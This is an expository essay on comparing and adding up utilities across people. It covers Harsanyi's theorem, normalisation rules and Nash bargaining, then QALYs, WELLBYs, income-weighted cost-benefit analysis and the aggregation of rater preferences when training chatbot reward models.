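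Harsanyi's supporters reply that an observer should set her own tastes aside, imagine having Ann's preferences and then Bob's, and ask how well the world satisfies each. Hausman answers that this only restates the question. Psychologists know something about how people come to have their preferences, but no psychological law puts the satisfaction of Ann's preferences and Bob's on a common scale. Hausman is criticizing the theory that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. If well-being is instead a feeling, or a list of goods such as health and friendship, an observer who imagines being Ann and then Bob at least has something to compare.

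### Agreeing on a unit

The cognitive scientist Louis Narens and the philosopher Brian Skyrms take a more radical view in their 2020 book *The Pursuit of Happiness*, which Browning and Veit review. They think there is no fact about how one person's unit of pleasure compares with another's, but that people believe there is one and "blunder around until they fall into a convention".

Narens and Skyrms would let people choose the convention openly. Ann and Bob would discuss how much each other's pleasures should count until they agreed on a rate, and researchers could then find out how many units each gets from a rota. The two might reach any of several stable agreements, depending on how much goodwill they have towards each other. The resulting comparisons have "a moral status rather than a factual one", because they express how people want to treat each other. So if a powerful group settles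 on a convention that counts everyone else's pain at a tenth of its own, we could call the convention unjust but not inaccurate.

Narens and Skyrms also propose multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them, which removes the need for a convention. Suppose one plan gives Ann 4 units of pleasure and Bob 3, while another gives her 2 and him 5. The products are 12 and 10, so the first plan is better. If we multiply Bob's numbers by ten, the products become 120 and 100, and the order stays the same. The method needs a real zero for each person, because adding a constant to Bob's numbers could change the order. They find this zero by asking what level of feeling is no better or worse than having no experience.

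The product has serious limits, most of which Narens and Skyrms admit. It doesn't work when some people are in pain and others aren't, since the product of a positive and a negative number makes no sense as a total. It can't compare groups with different members. It also gives conflicting answers about risk. Suppose a coin toss will give one of the two nurses 4 units and the other 1. The product is 4 whichever way the coin lands, so a sure 2.1 units each, with a product of 4.41, seems better. But before the toss each nurse's average is 2.5 units, and the product of those averages is 6.25, so the toss seems better.

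Browning and Veit think it is too early to conclude that there are no facts about how one person's pleasure compares with another's. They hope that neuroscience and research on animal welfare will eventually let us compare pleasures directly, and so add them up again. That hope is speculative, but Narens and Skyrms's claim also goes beyond the evidence, since a ratio may exist even if nobody can measure it.

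### Rough comparisons

We can often make a decision without an exact rate for comparing one person's utility with another's. Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. If a million people each lost as much as he gained by ordinary standards, he would have to be a million times as sensitive as they were for his gain to match their losses. We can reject that without knowing whether he was half or ten times as sensitive as the average Roman.

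Sen proposed using a range of rates and accepting only the rankings that hold throughout it. Suppose the manager is confident that Bob's unit is worth between half and twice as much as Ann's. Rota *a* is better than *b* below a rate of about 1.05 and worse above it, so she can't rank them. But *a* is better than *c* at every rate in the range. Even if Bob's unit is worth two of Ann's, *a* scores 1.1 and *c* scores 1. If a staff shortage rules out *b*, she should choose *a*. Bob would rather have *c*, so she couldn't have reached this conclusion from the rule that a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody.

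This is the method used earlier to represent the nurse's incomplete preferences with several utility functions. Each function now stands for a possible rate between two people's utilities instead of a way of weighing the nurse's pay against her free time.

Pivato supports rough comparisons between people by pointing out that each person's own mind changes, so people already compare minds that differ. Someone who says she enjoys the piano more now than she did as a teenager is comparing two selves with different tastes, moods and beliefs. Someone deciding whether to start therapy or take an addictive drug is choosing between future selves who will want different things. If people can make these comparisons, Pivato finds it plausible that they can also make some comparisons with others. In his model, each possible state pairs a mind with a set of physical circumstances, and we can rank some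 states but not all of them. Someone safe and healthy is better off than someone dying of a haemorrhagic fever, but two people in similar circumstances may not be comparable.

Ann's memory connects her with her teenage self but not with Bob. Pivato replies that each person might judge accurately among minds close to her own, and that we could chain these local judgements together. If Ann can compare herself with Carol, and Carol can compare herself with Bob, we can compare Ann with Bob. The judgements must be consistent where they overlap, and small errors may add up along a long chain, so the approach is more convincing for similar people than for very different ones.

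### Harsanyi's theorem

So far the manager has assumed that she ought to add utilities together. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, published in 1955, gives an argument for doing so. It concerns a fixed group of people and makes three assumptions. First, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for each person satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Second, the ranking of gambles by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms. Third, if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that the overall ranking must be given by a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

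We set the overall score at 0 for an outcome where both nurses have a utility of 0. We call the score *k* when Ann has a utility of 1 and Bob has 0, and *m* when Ann has 0 and Bob has 1. A coin toss between the last two outcomes has an overall score of (*k* + *m*)/2, because overall scores also obey expected utility. For each nurse, the toss is as good as a certain utility of 0.5. An outcome that gives both of them 0.5 for certain is therefore as good as the toss for everyone, so it must be as good overall, and its score must also be (*k* + *m*)/2. The same argument with other probabilities shows that the overall score is always *k* times Ann's utility plus *m* times Bob's.

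Some of the assumptions are controversial. Suppose there is one dose of a drug and two patients who would gain equally from it. If their utilities have equal weight, the theorem implies that giving the dose to either patient is exactly as good as tossing a coin. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the coin toss is better because it gives each of them a fair chance. Egalitarians have a different objection. Suppose that in one gamble both patients recover or both die, and in another exactly one recovers, with each patient having an even chance of recovery in both gambles. The gambles are equally good for each patient, so Harsanyi must treat them as equally good overall, but an egalitarian may prefer the first, in which the patients share the same fate.

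Even if we accept every assumption, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. The manager chooses rota *a* if *k* and *m* are both 1, but *b* if *k* is 1 and *m* is 10, and she satisfies Harsanyi's conditions either way. Requiring her to count everyone equally doesn't settle the weights, because she would first have to know which of Bob's gains is as large as one of Ann's. Greaves accepts this criticism and says that Harsanyi proved at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

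Sen and Weymark's objection, that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility might not be well-being, is a separate problem. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility equal to the square root of their well-being. One policy gives Ann a well-being of 100 and Bob 0, and another gives them 36 each. Total well-being is higher under the first policy, at 100 to 72, so a utilitarian would favour it. But total utility is higher under the second, at 12 to 10, so adding their utilities with equal weights favours the second policy. We would expect that choice from a prioritarian, who thinks that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

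The example assumes an exact scale of well-being, and Greaves doubts that anyone had one before the 1940s. She draws a comparison with the phrase "twice as big". If one cube is twice as big as another, it could have twice the width, twice the area of each face or twice the volume, and our ordinary use of "big" doesn't determine which.

She also considers measuring well-being by counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or by some quantity in the brain. But there might be many distinguishable levels between two states of great happiness and only a few between two states of misery, even if both changes matter equally. Gambles are at least connected to how much a change matters. If she is right, the prioritarian who adds up the square roots of one measure and the utilitarian who adds up the other will recommend the same policy in every case, and disagree only about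 what to call "well-being". However, her argument concerns the scale within each life and doesn't provide the missing weights.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

One way to choose the weights is normalisation, which puts different agents' utilities on one scale so that they can be added. The simplest rule scores each agent's worst option 0 and their best option 1. Ann's and Bob's scores already have this form, so rota *a* wins by 1.05 to 1.00.

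Another rule gives everyone's scores the same variance, a measure of spread. The manager divides each nurse's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If the manager treats the five rotas as equally likely, Ann's standard deviation is 0.4 and Bob's is about 0.364. Ann's preference for *a* over *b* becomes 1/0.4 = 2.50, and Bob's preference for *b* over *a* becomes 0.95/0.364 = 2.61, so *b* now wins.

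| Rota | Ann | Bob | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 2.64 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| *c* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| *d* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| *e* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first rule assumes that the difference between the best and worst rotas matters equally to both nurses. The second assumes that the typical difference between rotas matters equally to them. Bob's scores for *c* and *d* are close to his average, which lowers his variance, so the second rule stretches his scale more than Ann's. Neither assumption is based on evidence about the nurses. If Ann cares a great deal about the rota and Bob hardly cares, both rules will remove that difference.

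Both results can also change when someone adds a rota that nobody would choose. Suppose the manager adds an exact copy of *e*, which is the worst rota for Bob and ties for worst for Ann. This doesn't affect anyone's range, but with equal variances Ann's preference for *a* over *b* rises to 2.68 and Bob's opposite preference falls to 2.60, so *a* wins. Suppose instead that she adds a rota that Ann scores at −0.1 and Bob at 0. With equal ranges, Ann's scale now runs from −0.1 to 1, which shrinks her preference for *a* over *b* to 0.91. Bob's preference is still 0.95, so *b* wins. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the decision without changing what either nurse wants.

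Nurses who know the rule may also exaggerate. With equal ranges, Bob could produce a tie by reporting a score of 0 for *a* instead of 0.05. People who expect a close contest do best to score every option at either 0 or 1. Supporters of equal variances, who include the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and William MacAskill, can point out that someone who pushes all her scores to the extremes raises their variance, so the rule shrinks them again. But Ann can still gain by exaggerating if she knows that *b* is the main rival to *a*. If she reports 1 for *a*, −1 for *b* and 0 for the rest, her preference for *a* over *b* counts for 3.16, and *a* wins.

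Hausman argues that anyone who thinks well-being is the satisfaction of preferences has to use a version of the equal-range rule. If Ann and Bob are each at the bottom of their rankings, none of their preferences are satisfied, so neither can be less satisfied than the other. The same reasoning makes them equal at the top. His scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, not just the options on the manager's list, and his argument doesn't rely on fairness. The argument works only if people have utilities on an interval scale with a top and a bottom, and he thinks few people come close to having such utilities.

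Even then, the results are strange. Suppose Ann's life is 0.8 of the way from the worst life she can imagine to the best. If she then imagines a better life that doubles the length of her scale, her score falls to 0.4, although nothing else about her life has changed. A reader in an online discussion of Hausman's paper objected that the rule would make a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as important as a human's, assuming that bacteria have preferences. Hausman doesn't recommend the rule. He thinks such consequences are a reason to stop identifying well-being with the satisfaction of preferences.

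### Bargaining instead of comparing

Ann and Bob could also negotiate, which might seem to make comparisons unnecessary. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the outcome that maximises

(*u*_A − *d*_A) × (*u*_B − *d*_B),

where *u*_A and *u*_B are their utilities and *d*_A and *d*_B are what they would get if they failed to agree. Multiplying Bob's scale by ten multiplies every product by ten, as in Narens and Skyrms's method, and adding a constant to it changes nothing, because the constant cancels when we subtract *d*_B.

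Suppose the nurses will get rota *e* if they don't agree, and are willing to draw lots between *a* and *b*. If the draw selects *a* with probability *p* and *b* otherwise, Ann's expected utility is *p* and Bob's is 1 − 0.95*p*. The product of these utilities is largest when *p* is about 0.53. They should therefore hold a draw with a 53 per cent chance of *a*, which is worth 0.53 to Ann and 0.50 to Bob on their own scales.

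Nash proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions. It never selects an outcome when another would make one person better off without making the other worse off. It doesn't depend on the units or zero points of their utility scales. It treats people in identical positions identically. Removing an option they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome, provided it doesn't change what happens if they fail to agree.

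In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last condition with a requirement that someone whose possibilities improve shouldn't end up with less. Under their rule, each person gets the same fraction of the most she could gain. If Ann and Bob, who care only about the money, are dividing £2 and Bob can receive at most £1, Nash's rule gives them £1 each. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives Ann £1.33 and Bob 67p, because she could gain twice as much as him. Both rules include a view about what is fair, though neither compares how much the money matters to Ann and Bob.

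Bargaining also takes no account of need. Suppose Ann is rich and values every pound equally, while Bob is poor and his utility is the square root of the money he receives. If they divide £100 and get nothing without an agreement, Nash's rule gives Bob only £33. His first few pounds matter more to him than later ones, so he is more anxious than Ann to avoid ending up with nothing, which weakens his bargaining position. Someone who compared their gains would probably give Bob more.

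Threats make this worse. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing £10, both value every pound equally, and Ann can destroy £200 of Bob's property without losing anything herself if they fail to agree. Under Nash's rule, the £200 that Bob keeps counts as part of his gain from the agreement, so Ann gets the whole £10. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, she gets £9.55. We could exclude threats when setting the no-agreement outcome, but we would then need a standard for which starting points are fair. A baby who would die without care has almost everything to gain from an agreement and nothing to threaten anyone with, so either rule could leave her with little more than survival.

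## How estimates are added up in practice

Health services, governments and AI companies routinely add up gains and losses across people, although there is no agreed way to compare one person's utility with another's. Each uses a convention that counts some unit as equally valuable whoever receives it.

| What is at stake | What people answer | What counts the same for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment | How many years of life they would give up to be healthy | A year in full health |
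| Well-being policy | How satisfied they are with their life, from 0 to 10 | One point for one year |
| Public spending | What they would pay | A pound, sometimes adjusted for income |
| Training a chatbot | Which of two answers is better | One comparison |

### Years of healthy life

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to pay for. Some treatments lengthen life and others make it better, so NICE measures both benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health is one QALY, and a year in poor health is a fraction of one.

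The fraction usually comes from a time trade-off. Suppose a man thinks ten years with constant back pain are as good as seven years in full health. Each year with the pain is then worth 0.7 of a healthy year to him. Curing the pain for ten years gains 3 QALYs, and keeping him alive for ten more years with the pain gains 7.

Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state, so interviewers add ten healthy years before the bad ones. If a woman would accept four healthy years instead of ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad state, she would give up six healthy years to avoid ten bad ones, so each year in that state has a value of −0.6.

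These calculations assume that every year of life matters equally to the person answering. Suppose the last three of the ten years matter only half as much to the man as the first seven. Ten healthy years are then worth 8.5 of the early years to him, so his answer of seven implies that the pain has a value of 7/8.5, or 0.82. The usual calculation would still give 0.7, which exaggerates how bad the pain is.

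NICE can use a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D, which patients in clinical trials often fill in, instead of interviewing every patient. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A value set, which researchers estimate from the general public's time trade-offs, turns each combination of answers into a number. The newer version of the questionnaire has five levels for each topic, giving 3,125 possible health states. For the latest British value set, Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, report interviews with 1,200 adults about 102 of these states. The researchers dropped answers that participants said they would reconsider, then used a statistical model to estimate values for the other states. The worst state has a value of −0.567, according to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*.

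Setting death at 0 and full health at 1 for everyone is a form of normalisation, like scoring each nurse's worst rota 0 and her best 1. It can hide large differences between people. If Ann's desire to live is twice as strong as Bob's, but both would give up three years in ten to avoid back pain, their answers are identical. The convention counts a healthy year equally for everyone, rich or poor, young or old.

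NICE makes some exceptions. It gives extra weight to QALYs for people with the most severe conditions, and it can pay £100,000–£300,000 per QALY for treatments for ultra-rare diseases. NICE (2026) announced in April that its standard range had risen to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. According to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026), the British government had agreed to raise the range from £20,000–£30,000 in a medicines trade deal with the United States. Politicians therefore decided how much to pay per QALY, although time trade-offs help determine how many QALYs a drug provides.

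### Disabled patients and new health values

The main objection to QALYs concerns disability. Suppose a drug would give each of two patients ten more years of life. The first would be in full health, while the second uses a wheelchair and has a health state valued at 0.7 in the value set. Saving the first gains 10 QALYs and saving the second only 7. The philosopher John Harris argued in 1987 that this is unjust, because the second patient may want to go on living just as much as the first.

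Defenders reply that health services use QALYs to compare treatments, not to choose between patients at the bedside. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for judging public spending, says that its standard money values for QALYs and for preventing deaths aren't meant for emergencies or rescues. The defenders' reply is incomplete, because a drug for a disease that mostly affects disabled people will still gain fewer QALYs per life saved. Defenders can add that if a year in a wheelchair counted as a full QALY, restoring someone's ability to walk would gain no QALYs.

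The conflict would remain even if analysts used patients' own values. People who live with a condition often rate it as less bad than people who only imagine it do, perhaps because they have adapted. If wheelchair users put their state at 0.9 instead of 0.7, ten more years of life would gain them 9 QALYs rather than 7, but ten years of restored mobility would gain only 1 rather than 3. One way to avoid the conflict is to count every added year of life equally and use the health values only for improvements in quality. Some American analysts report a measure of this kind alongside QALYs. It values extending disabled people's lives as much as extending anyone else's, but it also counts an extra year in severe pain as much as an extra year without it.

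Britain's NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt a new set of health values, according to Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the drug industry's trade association. The old set came from interviews in 1993 and used a questionnaire with three levels for each topic. The average value across all the states each questionnaire can describe rises from 0.137 to 0.322, according to Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*. This is partly because the old set took an extra 0.269 off any state that included an extreme problem.

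Giving bad health states higher values increases the estimated benefit of extending life in those states and reduces the estimated benefit of moving people to better ones. Suppose one drug improves a patient's health from 0.3 to 0.6 for ten years, and another gives a patient five more years of life at 0.5. The first drug adds 3 QALYs and the second adds 2.5. If new values put the first patient's health at 0.5 before treatment and 0.7 after it, and the second patient's at 0.65, the gains become 2 and 3.25. If the drugs cost the same, the second is now better value, although the effects of both drugs are unchanged.

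Biz and colleagues estimated the effect by putting the new values into the models behind 39 NICE decisions. The QALY gains from the 17 cancer treatments rose by an average of 12.5 per cent, and their cost per QALY fell by 11.1 per cent. Eleven treatments for other conditions improved patients' lives without extending them. Their QALY gains fell by an average of 37.5 per cent, and their cost per QALY rose by 61.4 per cent. With that increase, a treatment costing £20,000 per QALY would now cost about £32,000, which is above NICE's old range but within its new one.

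NICE argues that the population, health care and public awareness of health have changed since the 1990s, and that methods of eliciting preferences have improved. These changes are good reasons to update the values, but they also make it hard to tell how much of the difference between the old and new values comes from a change in what people want. Biz and colleagues found pairs of health states that the two value sets rank in opposite orders, and they attribute such reversals to differences in the participants, valuation method and statistical model.

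### One point of life satisfaction

The EQ-5D captures little of the value of a park or a choir. For benefits like these, British officials can use the WELLBY, or well-being year, which is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, rather than how much a park has improved their lives, then look for statistical relationships between the answers and circumstances such as unemployment or access to green space.

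To compare WELLBYs with costs, officials need a price for each WELLBY. The Treasury's 2021 *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, by MacLennan, Stead and Little, recommends £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The two ends of the range come from different kinds of evidence.

HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* explains that the lower figure starts from the government's price for a QALY, which is a year in full health. To turn that price into a value for one point of life satisfaction, we need to know how many points a year in full health is worth. Suppose a QALY is worth £70,000, and people in full health are seven points more satisfied than people in a state as bad as death. Each point is then worth £10,000 a year.

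The upper figure comes from evidence about how income affects life satisfaction. If an extra £1,000 a year raises satisfaction by a sixteenth of a point, and further increases have the same effect, it takes £16,000 to raise it by a whole point. If the true effect of income is half as large, it takes £32,000. Such estimates can be enormous, as they were for unemployment in Kaiser and Lepinteur's study. HACT describes the Treasury's approach to the income evidence as conservative.

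The recommended £13,000 is halfway between the two figures. The UK government's background paper to *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* explains that the value was meant to be easy to use, fit existing guidance and not disadvantage particular groups. It gives every point the same price. If each extra pound adds less to satisfaction as people get richer, a rich person would have to receive more money than a poor person to gain a point. Prices based on each person's own trade-off would therefore value a point of satisfaction more highly for the rich than for the poor.

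The Scottish Government has used this method to value moving unemployed people into work, since people with jobs are more satisfied with their lives even after researchers allow for income. Suppose a scheme costs £12,000 for each person it gets into work, and the job raises that person's satisfaction by half a point for two years, which is one WELLBY. If we ignore wages, the scheme's benefit exceeds its cost at £13,000 per WELLBY but not at £10,000. The *Green Book* of 2026 defines the WELLBY but refers officials to the supplementary guidance for the latest price.

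Critics can object that a point isn't the same amount of well-being for everyone, because the steps between points are unequal, as in Bond and Lang's argument, and people use the scale differently. Ratings are most reliable for telling whether something is good or bad for people, but a policy's money value also depends on how large its effect is.

Comparing policies that save lives with policies that improve them also requires a neutral point, the level of satisfaction at which a life is no better or worse than being dead. Ten more years of life at a satisfaction of 7 are worth 70 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, but 50 if it is 2. Raising the satisfaction of 60 people by one point for a year is worth 60 WELLBYs either way, so it ranks below the ten extra years if the neutral point is 0 and above them if it is 2. We can't tell from people's ratings of their lives which neutral point is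 right.

Users of the WELLBY reply that leaving it out doesn't make a decision neutral, because an official who can't put a number on loneliness may in effect count it as zero. The *Green Book* also points out that well-being values are based on what people have experienced, whereas surveys of willingness to pay often ask people to predict how they would behave.

### Adding up what people would pay

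For detailed comparisons of shortlisted options, the *Green Book* recommends cost-benefit analysis, which expresses as many effects as possible in pounds. Analysts start from market prices. When something has no price, they can estimate its value from what people do, such as how much more people pay for houses near green space, or how much time and money visitors spend to reach a free park. If there is no good evidence of this kind, analysts can ask people what they would pay.

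Adding up estimates without adjustment treats a pound as equally valuable to everyone. Suppose a council can afford to put a quieter surface on only one of two roads, each with the same number of homes. Households on the first road have twice the median income and would each pay £200 for the quiet. Households on the second have half the median income and would each pay £100. The unadjusted totals favour the first road, even though households on the second may be losing more sleep.

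The *Green Book* allows analysts to correct for this with a welfare weight:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3.

Analysts first adjust household incomes for household size. A pound to a household on half the median income then counts 2^1.3 = 2.46 times as much as a pound to one on the median, while a pound to a household on twice the median counts 0.41 times as much. With these weights, the quieter surface is worth £81 to each household on the first road and £246 to each on the second, so the second road ranks higher.

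The exponent is the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. At 1.3, a 1 per cent rise in income lowers the value of the next pound by about 1.3 per cent. The *Green Book*'s figure comes from a review of international evidence. The household on half the median would have a weight of 2 if the elasticity were 1, and a weight of 4 if it were 2. American guidance from 2023, which the Trump administration has since revoked, used 1.4, which would give the same household a weight of 2.64.

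Researchers have estimated the elasticity from choices between gambles, saving decisions and surveys of life satisfaction. These methods don't all measure the same thing. Choices between gambles, for example, may also reflect a dislike of risk. The weights also assume that everyone with the same income gains equally from an extra pound. That may be reasonable for large groups, but it is wrong for a person with expensive medical needs.

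The formula gives extreme weights to very low incomes. At 1 per cent of the median, a pound would count almost 400 times, so a few households could determine the outcome of a national policy. Analysts can avoid this by setting cut-offs beyond which the weight stays fixed. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, admits that these cut-offs are arbitrary and sometimes make a noticeable difference, and recommends that analysts agree on common ones.

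The most important objection is that weights can justify wasteful projects. Suppose a project takes £100 from a household with twice the median income and gives £40 to one with half the median. Society loses £60 overall, but the weights count the loss as £41 and the gain as £98, so the project passes. If the government could instead tax the richer household £100 and give the poorer one £80 after the costs of the tax system, both the project's supporters and the poorer household should prefer the tax. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* makes a related criticism of the American weights, that applying them to property losses could create substantial inefficiencies.

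Supporters reply that leaving out the weights isn't neutral either. Acland and Greenberg's *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* describes one type of weight as a correction for a bias in willingness to pay. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that with the right weights, a dollar of impact represents the same welfare at any income. The objection about taxes is strong when the government would make the transfer, but otherwise the poorer household gains nothing from the possibility of a better policy. The *Green Book* leaves the decision to ministers and requires analysts to show weighted results next to unweighted ones.

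Income weights need particular care when a policy affects safety. The *Green Book* values a small reduction in the risk of death at an average for the whole population, so protecting rich people isn't worth more than protecting poor people. If an analyst then applied the income weights, preventing the death of someone on half the median income would count 2.46 times as much as preventing that of someone on the median. One could justify using the same value for everyone by assuming that people with half the income would pay 1/2.46 as much for safety, which would exactly offset their higher weight. But if they would pay half as much, the weighted value of their safety would still be 23 per cent higher than that of someone on the median income. The critique of the American weights rejects the assumption that the two effects cancel completely.

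The same reasoning applies to people living at different times. The *Green Book* discounts most benefits by 3.5 per cent a year for the first 30 years, partly because people will probably be richer in future and an extra pound will matter less to them. At that rate, £1,000 in five years' time counts as £842 today. The *Green Book* discounts benefits to health and life by only 1.5 per cent a year, because an extra year of life shouldn't be worth less to people just because they are richer. A health benefit worth £1,000 in five years' time counts as £928 today.

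### Scoring a chatbot's answers

AI developers often ask people which of two chatbot answers is better. They use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each possible answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. They usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which treats all the raters as if they shared one utility function and disagreed only because of noise.

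Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The developer shows raters each pair equally often.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. But B gets the highest score, because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins, across all its comparisons, equal to its actual number, and B wins most often. The fitted model predicts that B will beat A 58 per cent of the time, but B actually does so 40 per cent of the time.

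Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooling comparisons in this way ranks answers by their average share of wins, a rule known in elections as the Borda count. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score, so a real reward model will follow the rule only approximately.

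The ranking depends on which comparisons the developer collects. Without answer C, A would beat B. A would also come first if raters compared A and B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If a little over a third of those who like A best falsely said that they preferred C to B, B's average would fall below 60 per cent and A would win.

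B may be the right answer. Nobody ranks it last, while 40 per cent of raters rank A last. If every rater's utilities are 2 for her first choice, 1 for her second and 0 for her third, the average is 1.4 for B and 1.2 for A. The Borda count is therefore defensible when the steps between ranks matter about equally to everyone. It is another form of normalisation, because it replaces each rater's utility for an answer with the share of the other answers that she ranks below it.

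The stronger objection is that this removes information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. Suppose including the information lowers utility by 1 unit for each of the 80 per cent who don't need it and raises it by 10 for each of the others. The average user gains 1.2 units, but raters vote against the information by four to one. If the poorer students gained only 3 units each, the average user would lose 0.2, but the votes would be the same, so no method could distinguish the two cases using only the votes.

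Comparisons do reveal something about strength of preference if each rater's choices are noisy. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility when utilities vary around each answer's average in the same well-behaved way. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because users differ far more in how much they value that information than in how much they value most other things a chatbot might tell them.

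They propose estimating a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign to the developer that raters disagree or are applying different standards. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. Using prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, they measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on all the data made this mistake 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 13.4 per cent for a model that estimated ranges and scored each answer by the bottom of its range. On ordinary prompts, the model that estimated ranges was slightly worse at identifying the more helpful answer, doing so 66.2 per cent of the time compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

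Most of the improvement comes from judging each answer by the bottom of its range, rather than from estimating ranges at all. When the same model used the average of each range, it preferred the harmful answer 32.1 per cent of the time, more often than the ordinary model. Using the bottom of the range is also a moral choice, because it gives most weight to whoever likes the answer least. That is sensible when the complaint is that an answer helps someone build a weapon, but less so when a few raters dislike useful information about grants.

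Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no alternative would beat more than half the time. It does not score the answers. In the example with three answers, it chooses A. In 2025 Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang compared the methods by how far the average user's utility could fall below the best achievable level. Nash learning had the best worst-case guarantee, and standard methods could do much worse. Their analysis assumes that each user's choices follow her own Bradley–Terry model, so it relies on the noise in those choices to measure how much people care.

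Developers can also have a chatbot give different answers to different people, whereas the nurses' manager needed one rota for both Ann and Bob. The college adviser could ask students about their family's income and mention Pell Grants to those who might qualify, without deciding whose preferences count for more.
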